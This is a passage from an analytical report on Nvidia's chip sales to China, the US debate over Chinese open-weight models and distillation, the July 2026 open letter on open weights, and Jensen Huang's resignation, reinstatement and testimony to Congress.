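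Nvidia has also sold chips in China, on terms that Washington kept changing. In August 2025 the White House agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell chips there in return for 15% of the sales, a deal that divided Congress, according to Fortune (2025). That December President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers, and the government's share rose to 25%. Regulators approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to a ChinaTechNews opinion article, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

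Opponents of these sales thought the earlier controls had worked. In a December 2025 letter about the H200, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, told the commerce secretary that China remained far behind in total computing power. The committee's summary, *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), attributes China's low chip production to American export controls.

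In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia shipped China $2.4 billion of data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2% of its revenue. On November 17 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said these shipments had stopped, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

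The larger risk for Nvidia is longer-term. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Global Times that Chinese developers who cannot count on Nvidia's chips will adapt their software to domestic ones. Nvidia's advantage rests partly on CUDA, the software platform that programmers use to run AI on its chips, and that advantage shrinks once models run reliably on other hardware. The mechanism is plausible, although Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons to print the argument that American pressure will backfire. If the most popular open models ran best on Huawei's chips, companies hosting those models outside China would have a reason to buy the chips too.

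The measures under discussion in Washington would therefore have affected Nvidia and the American developers in different ways.

| Measure | Nvidia | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using Chinese models | May lose sales to American hosts of those models, but Nemotron may gain users | Face fewer cheap rivals in the United States, though not abroad |
| Entity List | May lose sales to the listed companies | Rivals get fewer American chips, but customers can still use their published models |
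| Penalties for distillation through false accounts | Little direct effect | Rivals find it harder to train on their answers |
| Tighter chip controls | Loses sales in China | Rivals find it harder to train new models |

Nvidia's most direct loss would come from Entity List restrictions or tighter chip controls, neither of which stops an American company from running K3. A ban on using Chinese models might cost Nvidia little if customers switched to closed models that also run on its chips. Immediate sales therefore explain Huang's opposition to chip controls better than his opposition to a ban.

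### What Anthropic and OpenAI could gain or lose

Chinese open models put pressure on the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. In July both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to show investors that they could make money. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named them, along with Google, as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. But they are also Nvidia's customers, and Axios suggested that restrictions could hurt them by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption.

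Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave reasons that do not depend on Anthropic's commercial interests. He argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they become more capable, because their developers cannot revoke or update the weights after release. He also warned that people could misuse such models for cyber or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States does.

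Those reasons support different policies. American open-weight models can be misused as much as Chinese ones. The danger of a more powerful China is a reason to limit its access to chips, but forbidding an American company to use K3 would not stop Beijing from building a better model.

On July 22, Axios described American developers as lobbying Washington to shut out Chinese models. Anthropic replied on July 27 that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). It asked instead for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The denial concerns open-weight models in general, so it does not quite answer a charge about Chinese ones, but a crackdown on distillation would still let Americans use models that already exist.

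### What an interest shows

A company may have a financial reason to say something true. Outsiders can use its financial interest to judge how much to trust its word, and so which claims they need to check by other means.

Huang's statement that cheap models raise demand for chips is weak evidence that they do, because Nvidia's chief executive would probably say so either way. Suppose someone thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true before hearing him make it. If the chance of his making it is 95% when it is true and 90% when it is false (invented figures), hearing him should raise that estimate only to 51%. Judging the claim requires other evidence, such as chip sales and customers' use of AI.

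Huang's reassurance about backdoors also needs outside testing, because customers, not Nvidia, would bear most of the harm from flawed code. Anthropic's charge against Moonshot needs outside checking too, which an independent auditor could do if Anthropic opened its records.

Nvidia and other supporters of open models acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. This admission deserves more trust because it goes against their interests. Amodei, on the other side of the debate, makes the same point, so it is largely undisputed.

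Commercial interests also affect which true facts a company publicises. Nvidia stressed that defenders need models they can run on their own machines, while Anthropic's researchers published tests showing how easily users could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Both points can be right, and a reader who heard only one company would have an incomplete account.

### The open letter of July 24

In his first post on X, on July 24, Huang shared *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), a three-page letter from 25 companies and organisations. Willison credits Microsoft with organising it. The signatories included Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Many signatories sell hardware, develop open models, or build products on other companies' models. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which have long promoted open-source software,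 also signed.

The signatories compared open weights to the open-source software that most of the internet now depends on. They argued that open models let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training it themselves, keep customers from getting locked into one supplier, and allow more people to find and fix weaknesses. They wrote that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", almost the phrase Huang had used with Axios.

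They asked the government to widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Wider access to computing would also help Nvidia, because much of the money for it would go to chips.

The signatories took a position on distillation close to Huang's. They called it a widely used technique in a long tradition of learning from existing technology, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns, and wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them. This leaves open the hardest question, which is what laws collecting Claude's answers through false accounts would break.

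Shepard (2026) pointed out that the letter never mentions China or Moonshot. A company could sign it and still want Washington to restrict Chinese models, since American open models would remain available. CrowdStrike was one of the first signatories despite its earlier findings about DeepSeek's code. Cohere signed later and then published its warning about Qwen.

Tom's Hardware observed that none of the first 25 signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) sold access to a closed frontier model, though Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI. OpenAI and Google signed within three days, and by August 3 the list had grown to more than 270 names. It included Amazon, SpaceX, DoorDash, and Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel, but not Anthropic.

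OpenAI's signature weakens the claim that every seller of closed models wants the government to suppress open ones. But OpenAI may have given up little by signing, because it could support open weights in principle and still accuse Chinese developers of distillation, as it did with Moonshot in September.

### Huang in Washington

On July 27 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members included Thinking Machines and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The alliance wanted regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia wrote in its announcement that the world also needs closed models, which fits Huang's July advice to rent closed models for general work.

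Huang went to Washington the next day to address lawmakers' and officials' worries about open models and Chinese competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026). He discussed open models with Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee. Hess's headline, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns US officials about banning Chinese open-weight models* (2026), describes a more pointed message than that of the open letter, which did not mention China.

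More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published a different appeal that day, called Pacing the Frontier. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. Their request conflicts with Huang's view that the underlying technology should advance as fast as possible, though they did not ask for a ban on Chinese models.

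Huang's critics could also point out that his argument resembled one made by China's president, Xi Jinping. On July 17 Xi had called for openness in AI and opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, thought this created a problem for the American coalition, especially as Huang had once said that China would win the AI race. The resemblance is politically awkward, but it does not affect whether K3 is safe to run.

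The campaign's effect is hard to judge. The administration's August framework gave Huang what he wanted on open models, but Bessent and the White House had defended such models before his visit.

### The chip inquiries and Huang's resignation

By November, Washington's questions for Jensen Huang were about chips rather than models. They centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia hardware, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. According to the opinion article in ChinaTechNews, the Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed's chips reached China, and the company facilitated at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia shipments. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

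Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on November 12, amid scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement and appointed Kress as interim chief executive. The company then set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back.

The pressure continued after he left. On November 22 Bessent said on CBS that he wanted to find out who at Nvidia had known about possible compliance failures, and how senior they were. Republican senator John Kennedy wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about how his department had enforced the chip rules. Officials had approved many of the sales now being criticized.

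On November 23, days after Jones's statement, the board reversed itself and voted unanimously to reinstate Huang (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said that senior levels of the US government had given the board input, and that it was therefore confident his return posed no national security risk. Trump called the decision "correct and proper", according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

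Since Huang's reinstatement, independent directors have continued to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and he has promised to cooperate. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the week he returned, Nvidia Blackwell chips, a newer generation than Hopper, turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Their presence does not show who sent them or what Nvidia knew.

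### What Huang told Congress in December

Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors on December 1 and gave a statement to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Both times, he said that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy and that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing about her. He also said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China.

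On December 1 he said he did not "believe" that he had ever given her sensitive information, and on December 3 he said that he never had. He became more cautious about Megaspeed. He first said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Two days later he said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, acknowledged the recent press reports, and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. He could sincerely believe this even if Megaspeed had diverted chips.

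The top Republicans on the two House committees were dissatisfied. The chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee accused Huang of "willful blindness" to national security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

Huang also used both appearances to defend open models. He told House members that open models support American leadership, help researchers evaluate the safety of AI, and let start-ups build new businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*. In the Senate, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, set out three principles: that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest number, and that open models are important to "America's freedom to innovate".

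The first principle also supports selling Nvidia's chips abroad, and Huang argued against tighter export controls in his House statement. The second principle limits such sales, though it would still allow Nvidia to sell China older chips once American customers had better ones.

Huang's Senate statement in December was much narrower on models than his July interview, in which he had said that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. He told the Senate that America's approach to China and open models was a subject of "earnest policy debates", and he praised open models without mentioning their country of origin. His statement was compatible with banning K3 and promoting Nemotron. He neither repeated nor withdrew his claims about backdoors, distillation or the survival of American developers, but the hearing was mainly about chip exports.

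He also spoke differently about competition and government. In July he had rejected the idea of a race with an endpoint, but he now told senators that America "must win the global AI competition". He had wanted regulators to leave the underlying technology alone, and now added that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's duty was to comply, whatever the outcome. He was promising to obey a ban if one came, but he did not argue for one.

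Huang also changed his position on security. He told senators that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, and that the company now better understood how China and others might try to obtain restricted technology. He was talking about chips, and nothing in the Megaspeed affair is evidence of a backdoor in a Chinese model. But by December he had admitted underestimating one risk from China, after assuring Americans in July that they were mistaken about a different one.
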